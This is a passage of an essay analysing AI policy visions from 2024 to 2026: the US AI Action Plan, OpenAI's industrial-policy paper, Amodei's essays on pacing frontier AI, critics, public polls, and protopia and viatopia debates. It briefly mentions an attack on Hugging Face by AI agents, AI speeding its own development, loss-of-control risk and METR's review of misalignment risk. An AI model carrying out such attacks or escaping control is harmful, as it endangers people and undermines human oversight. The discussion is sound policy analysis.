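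America's AI Action Plan, published by the White House in July 2025, predicted that AI would bring new drugs, new materials and the text of ancient scrolls once thought unreadable. It told federal agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider giving less AI money to states with burdensome laws. It also called for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's earlier investigations, in case they placed too heavy a burden on AI companies. Alongside this deregulation, the plan included research on controlling AI systems and preparations against biological threats.

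Developers had already published similar hopes. A week before Trump took office, for example, OpenAI (2025) promised in an economic blueprint that small developers could thrive "along with companies of all sizes". But the plan differs from the developers' texts in important ways.

| Subject | Action Plan, July 2025 | Developers' earlier texts |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | An industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance | 50 to 100 years of medical progress in five to ten (Amodei, 2024) |
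| Other countries | American "global dominance" | A lead for democracies, which share the benefits with their supporters (Amodei, 2024) |
| Work | AI helps workers and does not replace them | Machines do most of the work, and power shifts to the owners of capital (Altman, 2021) |
| The government's job | Remove rules and speed up construction | Tax companies and land to pay every adult (Altman, 2021) |

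This similarity does not prove influence. The Republican Party's platform of July 2024 had already called for AI development rooted in "human flourishing" and promised to repeal Biden's order. Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* three months later, and OpenAI's blueprint came out three months after that, so neither text can explain the decision to repeal. Developers did have a chance to shape the rest of the plan. The White House asked for suggestions early in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic were among more than 10,000 who replied. To show that their suggestions changed the plan, a historian would need drafts, interviews with the advisers, or a passage with no other obvious source, like the clause on self-replicating machines in the 2003 nanotechnology act.

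The most revealing row is the one on work, where Trump's advisers promised the benefits but left out Altman's tax and his warning that workers could lose out. Legislators had likewise adopted Bellamy's gasworks and Howard's street layouts but not the more demanding parts of either plan.

### A study of three AI stories

Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), studied how such visions might narrow the choices governments consider. They used the idea of the sociotechnical imaginary, which Jasanoff and Kim had applied to nuclear power, and chose one text from each of three groups:

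- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity
- the investor Marc Andreessen, whose 2023 manifesto calls for faster technological growth and free markets
- the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present harms and defends people's right to refuse a technology

They compared what kind of future each text describes, who gains and loses, what part science plays, and how much people can change the outcome. Their main finding is that all three texts present the future as more or less settled unless readers accept one remedy. MIRI's remedy is a worldwide "off switch", Andreessen's is unregulated innovation, and DAIR's is a transfer of power to the communities that technology affects.

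Oldenburg and Papyshev saw similar assumptions in government policy. Biden's order, for example, applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and they thought this treated danger as something that simply grows with computing power. Their criticism seems a little unfair, because an official can use a rough threshold without believing it is exact.

Oldenburg and Papyshev use one text to represent each movement, which is a small sample, and they chose the groups because they disagreed about risk, so disagreement between the texts is unsurprising. The similarity between them is more interesting, although fatalism is hard to find in the text from DAIR, whose central claim is that people can say no. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they cannot tell whether these ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route. They also cite a 2022 comparison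 by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that China, the United States, France and Germany had all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Governments were therefore writing this way before ChatGPT existed, which is another reason to be cautious about crediting developers' recent essays with bringing these ideas into policy.

### OpenAI's twenty ideas

In April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper that did discuss who would lose from AI. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presented its ideas as a starting point for others to challenge or choose among. The company's newsletter, OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, lists all of them. They fall roughly into five groups:

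- Work: a formal say for workers in how employers use AI, shorter hours or better pay when AI raises output, benefits that follow people between jobs, more jobs in care and education, and help for workers who start businesses
- Money: taxes that rely more on capital and less on wages, a public wealth fund, and stronger safety nets
- Access: affordable AI for everyone, a bigger electricity grid, and laboratories that use AI to speed up science
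- Safety: tools against misuse, ways to verify what AI systems have done, audits of the most capable models, plans for containing dangerous ones, incident reports, and an international network of AI institutes
- Accountability: company structures that protect the public interest, limits on governments' own use of AI, and ways for the public to influence how AI systems behave

The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) describes some of these proposals in more detail. OpenAI wanted trials of a 32-hour week. It also wanted unemployment payments and wage insurance to rise automatically when job losses from AI passed a set level, then fall when conditions improved. These automatic increases are a good way to plan under uncertainty, because the government would spend the extra money only if the harm occurred. But somebody would have to decide which job losses AI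 had caused, and economists already disagree about that.

The wealth fund would buy shares in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and pay the returns to citizens, much as Alaska shares its oil revenue. The paper covers far more subjects than Altman's 2021 essay, but its plan for payments is less specific. OpenAI did not state who would contribute how much, so readers cannot calculate the payment per person, as they could from Altman's plan.

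OpenAI invited comments by email, held discussions at a new workshop in Washington, and offered grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for its AI services. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and stopped accepting them. In its announcement that day, OpenAI did not summarize the responses or indicate that it had changed any proposal. It would also choose which researchers got the grants. The invitation to comment was real, but a legislature that consults the public normally publishes the replies, and voters can remove its members.

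### Cover for weak rules, or a start on redistribution?

Reactions to the paper split largely over OpenAI's motives. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, quotes the harshest criticism, from Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. He argued that changes this large would require a great deal of political work, and that publishing the proposals without doing that work was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", meaning that OpenAI could look responsible while the government did nothing.

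OpenAI's record gave its critics some support. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, points out that SB 1047 had included audits, incident reports and a public computing service for researchers. OpenAI lobbied Newsom to veto that bill, then proposed similar measures in 2026. Salvaggio allows that OpenAI may have objected more to the details, or to a state imposing them, than to the aims. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, thought OpenAI's 2026 paper was an improvement on its earlier ones. But he noted that a political group heavily funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had campaigned against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law.

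Salvaggio also objected that the wealth fund would tie social programmes to the industry's success. A voter whose yearly payment depended on AI profits would have a reason to oppose rules that reduced those profits. OpenAI did propose diversified investments, and holding shares in many industries would weaken this effect.

Nicastro (2026) criticized the paper from the other side in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, published in the free-market magazine *Reason*. He liked the portable benefits and the help for new businesses, but he thought higher taxes on capital would discourage investment, and he did not trust the government to manage a fund. The tax proposals he objected to are hard to reconcile with the idea that the paper was only a public relations exercise, because a company that only wanted to avoid trouble with Washington would not obviously propose higher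 taxes on corporate income.

The best defence of OpenAI's paper is that it put redistribution on the agenda. Lucia Velasco, an economist who used to lead AI policy at a United Nations office, told Goldman that most governments still treated AI as a technology problem when it was a change in the structure of the economy. She also called OpenAI "the most interested party" and wanted others to take over the conversation. Gardels argued in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that the company had filled a gap left by unimaginative politicians. But Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, had handwritten notes showing that people had already made most of the paper's points at nine Senate forums in 2023 and 2024.

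An old idea can still gain attention when the head of a large company repeats it. There is little sign so far that the wealth fund proposal has influenced Congress, which has not created one. The discussion among developers began before OpenAI's paper, since Amodei had called for progressive taxes in January.

On safety, OpenAI has since gone further than Leicht expected. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September, Lehane (2026), who runs the company's global affairs, committed it to supporting compulsory national safety rules. He also endorsed four California bills, which cover subjects including independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors but would not redistribute anything. He said the company had previously declined to endorse some of them but reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI's abilities. These positions are hard to call nihilism,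 but the legislature had already passed all four bills when he endorsed them, and the Hugging Face break-in had made opposition awkward. OpenAI also wants a comprehensive federal law to override state laws on the same risks, so the strength of its position depends on how strict that federal law is.

### Amodei's case for limits

Amodei's three policy essays, published between June and November 2026, are a useful test of whether someone who expects enormous benefits from a technology can also support limits on it.

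In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared advanced models to airliners and called for a law requiring qualified outsiders to test the largest ones for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government would be able to block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic had previously mostly supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures, because Amodei feared that detailed rules written too early would miss the real dangers. He changed his mind after the company's Mythos Preview model showed how much harm AI could do to computer security. His proposal is close to piecemeal engineering, since he started with particular harms and expected to revise the rules as new ones appeared.

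He drew the opposite conclusion about medicine. New drugs usually take seven or eight years to get through regulation, and he worried that AI would produce far more candidates than regulators could handle. He asked regulators to decide now what evidence would allow AI simulations to replace some animal tests, dose trials and control groups. This resembles backcasting from the medical progress he had described in 2024. It is also a cautious way to act on a hope, since regulators can set the standard and never use it if the simulations turn out to be poor. His request that they avoid "excessive skepticism" is riskier, because they became sceptical after seeing promising drugs fail.

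He suggested helping people who lose work to AI through wage insurance, tax incentives for employers to keep staff, and possibly a basic income funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains. He wrote that people were worried because the risks were real, and rejected the view, popular in the industry, that AI just needed "better marketing".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) shifted his focus from testing models to slowing their development. He again predicted cures for most major diseases, now "in the next 5–10 years" rather than counting from the arrival of powerful AI. But AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of agents might do catastrophic damage within a year. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

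*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with an outline for legislation. The table compares its proposals with what Anthropic did without waiting for a law.

| Essay | Main proposals | Anthropic's own steps |
|---|---|---|
| June | Compulsory testing, and a government power to block models | Released a proposal for a law and a plan for displaced workers |
| September | Independent evaluators inside every leading company, then coordination among democracies and with authoritarian states | Committed to the evaluators, who have since begun work |
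| November | Risk assessments, audits, evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI, and a slower pace overall | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve |

These steps probably disadvantage Anthropic somewhat, but they may have little effect on safety. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei still considered a full stop neither feasible nor desirable.

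In places, Anthropic has also lobbied for weaker rules than the essays proposed. In June Amodei wanted the government either to test models itself or to authorise and inspect the private organisations that did. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that the company was circulating a bill in Congress that would not require evaluators to have a licence. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A court hearing might be one of the protections against political favouritism that Amodei had asked for in June, but a regulator that had to prove imminent catastrophe could rarely act early. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

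The essays therefore show that a hopeful author can argue for limits in some detail and accept a few of them, but they give less evidence about whether his company would accept a limit that harmed it.

### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, thinks that someone other than Amodei should decide. He accepts that Amodei means what he writes, but objects that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way.

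Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators at Anthropic, he argued, would work beside far better-paid employees and might soon apply for jobs there. He thought the arrangement looked more like that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron.

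Karpf is right that a voluntary inspector has little power, but he overstates Amodei's position when he writes that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. The June essay asked for compulsory tests and a government veto, and in September Amodei called on governments to require evaluators at other companies. Evaluators can also be useful without the power to punish. Karpf cites a critic who doubts the independence of METR, the kind of evaluator Amodei had in mind. A month later METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). It agreed that the current risk was probably low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was willing to criticize Anthropic publicly, although it could not make the company change anything.

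The White House has since adopted a similar approach. Companies signed its voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence at the end of September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Amodei's essay and OpenAI's call for national rules had both appeared about two weeks before the accord, and the Hugging Face attack had caused widespread alarm. The essay may have helped bring about the accord, but the dates alone cannot separate its effect from those of the other two events.

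Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. Karpf cites reports that Anthropic would tell investors it saw more than $30 trillion in potential revenue, roughly the annual output of the American economy. Investors will pay more for an AI company's shares if they believe AI will transform medicine and most office work, so the hopeful parts of Amodei's essays also help to sell Anthropic's shares. The warnings can serve the same financial interest, because they can make the technology sound more powerful and because rules that slow every company would protect whichever one is ahead.

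The proposals may still be right. But even the Atomic Energy Commission, a public body, struggled to both promote and regulate the nuclear industry, and a company with shareholders has a stronger reason to put promotion first. Karpf's test was whether Amodei would delay the share sale, and he had not. A company may be more candid in a prospectus than in an essay, because American law requires it to describe the risks investors face, though not those everyone else faces, and lets buyers sue over misleading claims.

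### What Americans expect and want

*The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) reports on Anthropic's August survey of its own staff and the American public. Of the staff who responded, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but differed on how fast it would improve, so better information about today's models would not close much of the gap.

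The staff may well be right, since developers' forecasts about capabilities have held up well. But they work for a company that gains if others share their expectations, and those who chose to respond may be more enthusiastic than those who didn't. Staff who expect this future also may not want it.

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats, asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about the futures that AI developers describe as successes. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, published these results in November:

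| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View a future run by AI negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Only 20 per cent of respondents welcomed a life without work, and 15 per cent were unsure. Teslo, who writes about biology and science policy, concluded that Americans were rejecting "AI gone right" as well as the dangers of AI.

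That claim is too broad, because none of these results is about medicine, and Teslo limits it elsewhere to "the socio-economic dimension". Americans seem to like the medical promises. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that they expected AI to help medicine advance, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found optimism about scientific progress. People may therefore want the medical part of Amodei's vision but dislike the part about work.

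In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, Teslo (2026) argued in September that medical progress would not win people over to AI, because their deepest fears were about losing control and purpose. To test this, a pollster would have to ask about the benefit and the loss together, for instance whether people would accept a cure for cancer if it came with the loss of most jobs.

The phrase "a world without work" is also ambiguous, since one person may picture a long holiday and another a life on welfare. An earlier Blue Rose survey was more specific, asking 12,000 people to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports that the most popular answer about ownership was an equal share for every citizen. Respondents also preferred a guaranteed job to a basic income. They would probably like the idea behind OpenAI's wealth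 fund, but a yearly payment would not replace what they value about work. OpenAI proposed more jobs in care and teaching but did not propose a job guarantee.

Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. The Blue Rose figures suggest that most Americans would press a button to stop AI, whereas CBS News found that they wanted to slow its development but not stop it. Someone asked only about a stop button may choose to press it because the alternative sounds like doing nothing.

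Blue Rose's politics are another reason for caution. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticised an earlier Blue Rose report on AI because its last slide showed which messages most increased support for Democrats. ITIF has its own interests, as a think tank that takes money from technology companies, and its criticism was not about the November poll. But other pollsters have found similar worries. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reported that Americans feared AI would hollow out the meaning of work.

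People agree much more about rules for AI than about any vision of the future. In September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 per cent of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

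## Proposals to aim at good conditions instead of an ideal society, 2021 to 2026

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reported that people agree more readily on single improvements than on whole ideal societies. He collected descriptions of such societies, wrote some himself, and asked several hundred people online to rate them. None averaged as much as 4 on a five-point scale (*Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*). Single features scored much higher, with "No one goes hungry" and "there is no violent conflict" both reaching at least 4.5 (*Visualizing Utopia*).

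### Why descriptions of utopia put readers off

Karnofsky thinks that utopias tend to sound dull, uniform and alien. A world without conflict sounds dull because people make friends by getting through difficulties together, and much humour is at somebody's expense. A detailed account of daily life sounds uniform because any one way of living suits only a few people. He tested this on a summary of *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a planned community where people work four hours a day and spend the rest on music, chess and tennis. Almost every sentence described an improvement, but he pictured fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain, even before he learned that members are not allowed to thank one another.

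An author can avoid this by describing only freedom and plenty and leaving readers to fill in the rest. The survey's highest-scoring description did this, but Karnofsky points out that such a world is hard to picture and therefore not very compelling. The detail that Amodei defends makes a world easier to picture, but it also gives possible supporters something to dislike.

The survey measured average appeal, which matters more for a government than for a commune. If 30 per cent of people gave a utopia 5 and everyone else gave it 3, it would average only 3.6, but it could still have enough keen supporters to fill many Nationalist clubs. High scores for single features, such as an end to hunger, are also easier to get than they look, because respondents did not have to say what they would give up for them.

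In his second essay, Karnofsky arranged possible utopias by how much they would change, from today's world without cancer to a world where everyone lives in constant pleasure. The version he found most satisfying is a waiting room with doors to several worlds. People can return to the room and choose again. He did not expect anyone to design a real utopia this way. He thought people could come to like a very different society if they reached it one step at a time, although they would reject it if someone described it to them today.

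### Protopia

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, had already named this kind of future "protopia" in *Protopia*, a 2011 post on his blog, The Technium. A protopia is a society that is slightly better each day than the day before. In a later essay, Kelly puts the improvement at 1 or 2 per cent a year. Over a century, 1 per cent a year makes something 2.7 times as good, and 2 per cent more than seven times.

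Kelly expects each solution to bring new problems, as ships brought shipwrecks and cheap food brought obesity. He still counts the result as progress because people end up with more choices. Three hundred years ago most people could only farm, while their descendants can be chefs or web designers. He also warns that a nuclear war or an asteroid could interrupt the compounding of these gains.

The percentages are figurative, since nobody has a single measure of how good a society is. If a country's incomes rise by 2 per cent and loneliness rises too, people who weigh the two differently will disagree about whether it is getting better or worse. Kelly's preference for more choices settles some of these cases, but not those where one person's new choice takes away someone else's.

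### Viatopia

William MacAskill wanted a goal that gave more direction than protopia without fixing an end state. Forethought, the research group where he works, published his essay on viatopia in January 2026. He argued that superintelligence would change the world about as much as the evolution of human beings did, and that almost nobody had described a good society to follow it. Without one, he argued, markets and rivalry between states would decide the result. In a footnote to the version titled *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026), he said that the essays by Amodei and Altman fall far short of a complete vision, because AI will do more than make people richer and healthier.

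A viatopia is a society "on track for a near-best future", whatever that future turns out to be. MacAskill compares it to higher ground that lost walkers climb to see where to go next. Given the poor record of past utopias, he expects our descendants to find our designs just as bad.

MacAskill objects that protopia, like piecemeal engineering, gives no way to rank the many enormous problems that superintelligence would bring at once. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, he warned that someone who starts with clear evils, such as death and poverty, might build AI as fast as possible to end them. He would accept a slower cure for disease in return for a lower risk of getting stuck in a terrible future, such as a permanent dictatorship.

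MacAskill told an interviewer that protopians have no positive vision at all, which is a little unfair to Kelly. Kelly calls protopia "primarily a labor of imagination", and his advice to avoid catastrophes and keep options open is close to MacAskill's.

MacAskill based his list of goals on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. He suggested five equivalents for a whole society:

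- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

He added some conditions that would help a society steer. It should keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, arrange debate so that better arguments win, make decisions that help people get what they value, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. He called the whole list provisional.

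The idea grew out of the "long reflection", which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord had proposed earlier. In a long reflection, humanity makes itself safe from disaster, then debates what a good life is before committing to anything. MacAskill now treats this as one possible viatopia. He also thinks the reflection might not take very long, because superintelligence could do much of the thinking.

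### Why survival might not be enough

MacAskill (2025) argued in *Better Futures* that avoiding disaster is not enough. In his example, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and the future, if we survive, will be only 10 per cent as good as it could be. Removing all the danger would then add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent of the best possible value. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much.

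These figures are close to MacAskill's own views, but the 10 per cent is a guess, and the conclusion depends on it. Many people would say that a world without poverty, disease or tyranny is nearly as good as it could be. If the figure were 90 per cent, removing the danger would add 18 per cent and improving the surviving futures only 8 per cent. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that if this more common view is right, viatopia "isn't that interesting", because society will probably get there anyway.

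### Is the list neutral?

The five goods suit a wide range of aims, but not everyone's. The brothers and sisters of Ephrata, who pulled their own carts, would not have wanted material abundance, and people who want a simpler life today may see new technological capability as a threat. The steering conditions are even less neutral. Someone who believes a scripture has settled how to live has no reason to want a society that keeps reopening the question. MacAskill expects some believers would rather not risk their faith by reflecting on it.

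David Mathers, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the list did not mention concentrated power or wealth. In the interview, however, MacAskill asked how widely a viatopia should share power and said he strongly favoured spreading it. Some people who worry about human extinction want power concentrated, because each additional group with dangerous technology might cause a catastrophe. MacAskill replied that a single ruler would probably have the wrong values and would be unlikely to correct them without anyone to argue back. People who agree on all five goods could therefore still disagree about whether one government should control superintelligence.

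### Who decides that a society is on track?

In another footnote, MacAskill defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A society with a 55 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 45 per cent chance of extinction, counted as zero, has an expected value of 55 per cent of the best. It therefore qualifies, although it fails the test of very low catastrophic risk. For people who don't think value can be measured like this, MacAskill offers another version, which requires a very high chance of a near-best outcome and would exclude this society.

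The probabilities are those that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would give. No such observer exists, so in practice whoever was in charge would make the judgment. Mathers asked why people who have been so bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's examples suggest an answer, since a teenager with no idea of a career can still tell that an education will be useful. But the teenager can learn from the many people who have already finished their education, while no society has yet been through superintelligence.

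Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy, doubted that people could agree on whether a debate is letting the better arguments win, because they disagree about which arguments are better. He thought only a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, convincing enough for everyone to accept, would solve this.

In the interview, MacAskill agreed with a more practical comparison, the convention that wrote the United States Constitution in 1787. The delegates did not agree on what America should become, but they agreed on procedures for making decisions, including a way to amend the Constitution. The convention is a good precedent for what he wants, but it also shows that a procedure is not neutral. Enslaved people had no vote when the delegates barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and prohibited any amendment on that point.

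### Could a regulator use it?

When the interviewer suggested that viatopia might be vacuous, MacAskill replied that it was deliberately a framework for organising thought. A regulator would need more than that. For example, she might have to decide whether to license an AI system that designs drugs but could also help someone design a virus. MacAskill's list includes both scientific capability and low catastrophic risk, but it gives no way to weigh one against the other. MacAskill found much the same fault in protopia.

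His preference for avoiding permanent losses does help her. She can restrict the system now and relax the rules later, but she cannot recall the design of a virus once it is public. She could also issue a licence that expires after two years, in line with the "explicitly temporary commitments" that MacAskill recommends in *Better Futures*. But a patient who dies while waiting for a drug is also a permanent loss, so she still has to estimate how many people would die either way.

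Another reader, Tristan Katz, thought the priority should be to delay superintelligence until it was safe, and that any positive vision of the transition should say so. He compared offering a positive vision now to describing a good nuclear future just before the bomb was invented. Jonas Hallgren replied that the case for delay depends on whether anyone can stop the technology, and that people often respond better to a suggestion than to a prohibition.

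### Markets and competing societies

Some readers preferred to let good futures emerge without anyone describing them. A commenter called Simon argued that markets might produce such futures if governments prevented any one company from monopolising superintelligence and taxed the harm that companies do to others. He said the theorems of welfare economics show that markets without failures maximise social welfare.

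Ord replied that the theorems do not show this. Under the first theorem, an ideal market reaches a point where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, but a world where one person has everything and eight billion are miserable can also meet that condition. Under the second, a market can reach the best outcome after the right transfer of wealth, so the transfer may be responsible for most of the benefit. Simon agreed that redistribution mattered and said he had not stressed it enough. His proposal therefore still needs somebody to decide how wealth should be distributed.

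Simon also suggested keeping many kinds of society and arranging for the ones with the happiest people to spread. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a similar "meta-utopia" of many communities that people could leave and that could not impose themselves on one another. The freedom to leave limited the damage at New Harmony. But competition favors whatever helps a society compete, which may not be what makes its people happy. The mill owners who toured New Lanark, for example, kept long hours at their own mills. People can also leave only if somewhere else will admit them, and a strong community may take over a weak one. An authority able to prevent that would itself need rules that all the communities accepted.

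Charbel Raphael, commenting in another forum discussion, wanted to combine these approaches. Small and medium-sized societies would test their own positive visions, a "protopia budget" would pay for solving the most pressing problems one at a time, and viatopia would be the societies' shared culture. He also drafted six principles for any organisation building superintelligence to sign: keep options open, spread power, make its systems correctable, protect people's ability to reflect, minimise catastrophic risk and share the benefits. Almost any AI company could sign these without changing its plans, because none includes a number or a penalty. The local experiments are the most useful part because they would produce evidence, but a single town cannot test the effects of superintelligence arriving everywhere.

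### Collecting many visions

Katherine Chandler and Rajesh Veeraraghavan of Georgetown University object to technological utopias because a few people imagine them and everyone else has to live in them. In *Messy Utopias*, they call for multiple futures that people keep repairing. One way to involve more people in imagining those futures is worldbuilding, a technique that novelists and screenwriters use to invent a consistent setting for a story.

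The largest such exercise about AI was the Future of Life Institute's 2022 *Worldbuilding competition*, which offered up to $100,000 in prizes and drew 144 teams from 44 countries. Each team described a world in 2045 where AI with general human-level ability had existed for at least five years. They wrote two stories about a day in somebody's life and a timeline with at least two events and one statistic for every year. A full timeline had more than 40 events, so no entry was likely to come true as written, and the institute told entrants it was not asking for predictions.

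The results varied widely. In "Core Central", by seven academics, the world shares one advanced AI system and may be moving beyond nation states, according to *Imagine*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast. In "Hall of Mirrors", which won a third prize, people keep the most general AI at a distance. Medicine improves, but inequality remains and the public splits into media bubbles whose members cannot agree with one another. The institute asked listeners whether they could get excited about a world with these tradeoffs.

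All entrants had to assume that no major war or other global catastrophe had occurred, and that the United States, the European Union and China had kept an uneasy balance of power. The contest could therefore compare futures, but it could not show which way of reaching them was safest. Later exercises partly correct this. Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* lists a 2025 website with 13 scenarios, some good and some bad. In a related course, students describe the world of 2035, and Existential Hope's *Worldbuilding Course Worksheet* requires them to name a crisis that their world overcame and a part of their story that might be too easy. This resembles mental contrasting, which worked fairly well for personal goals.

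There is little evidence of what worldbuilding achieves. The institute hoped that the entries would inspire real projects, but it was still debating how to reach a wider public when it launched the contest, and its pages report no measured effects. Participants in similar workshops generally enjoy them. In *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops* (2026), 31 people rated how well pictures of the future matched what they had imagined, on a scale from −3 to +3. Pictures made before the group discussion scored 1.00, and those made through it scored 1.87. The researchers caution that these ratings do not show how the images affected the discussion.

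Women banned from formal education reported higher aspirations and a greater sense of agency after helping to design an AI study companion, according to *Designing Safe and Accountable GenAI as a Learning Companion* (2026). The result is encouraging, but the women were designing a tool for their own use, which is very different from imagining a whole society.

Having many authors also does not guarantee a wide range of views. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a workshop where participants imagined the world they wanted in ten years and worked backwards from it. The groups kept returning to justice, community, democracy, personal control of data and the environment. People who chose to attend a workshop on openness in AI probably agreed about much of this beforehand.

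### Rewriting a promise

A government could also take an existing promise and add what it lacks. In September 2026 Amodei predicted that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. The table shows this prediction rewritten as a commitment that a government and an AI company might sign, with illustrative thresholds.

| Part | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Goal | By September 2036, cures for 11 of the 20 diseases that caused the most death and disability in 2026 |
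| What counts as a cure | Large trials show that it prevents at least 80 per cent of the deaths or disability, and patients can get it outside a trial |
| Conditions | Regulators publish the evidence they would accept for shorter trials. The company supplies computing power. Outside testers confirm that its AI gives no serious help with biological weapons |
| Dated indicators | Early 2029: 110 candidate cures in human trials. End of 2034: 11 have shown the required effect |
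| Responsible body | A panel that the legislature appoints, whose members own no shares in AI or drug companies |
| Rule for revision | If the total is less than half of an indicator, the panel explains why within 90 days, and public funding ends unless the legislature votes for a new target. If the weapons condition fails, the company withdraws that system at once |

The first indicator is the start of human trials. Amodei says a new drug takes seven or eight years to get through regulation, so a cure due in September 2036 should enter human trials by about early 2029. At the five-year end of his range, trials would have had to start by about early 2024, more than two years before he made the prediction. Cures by 2031 would therefore have to come from drugs already in trials, or from a much faster process.

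About one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved, so 11 successes would take about 110 candidates, or about 37 if AI tripled the success rate. Both figures are probably too low, because most approved drugs are far from being cures.

The commitment would have its own faults. A drug that halved deaths from heart disease would save millions of lives a year worldwide but would not count as a cure, so the panel should also report how many deaths the new treatments prevent. The company might concentrate on the 11 easiest diseases. It would also have little reason to give up a promise it can miss without penalty for one with a deadline, unless the government offered something in return, such as the quicker approvals Amodei has asked for.
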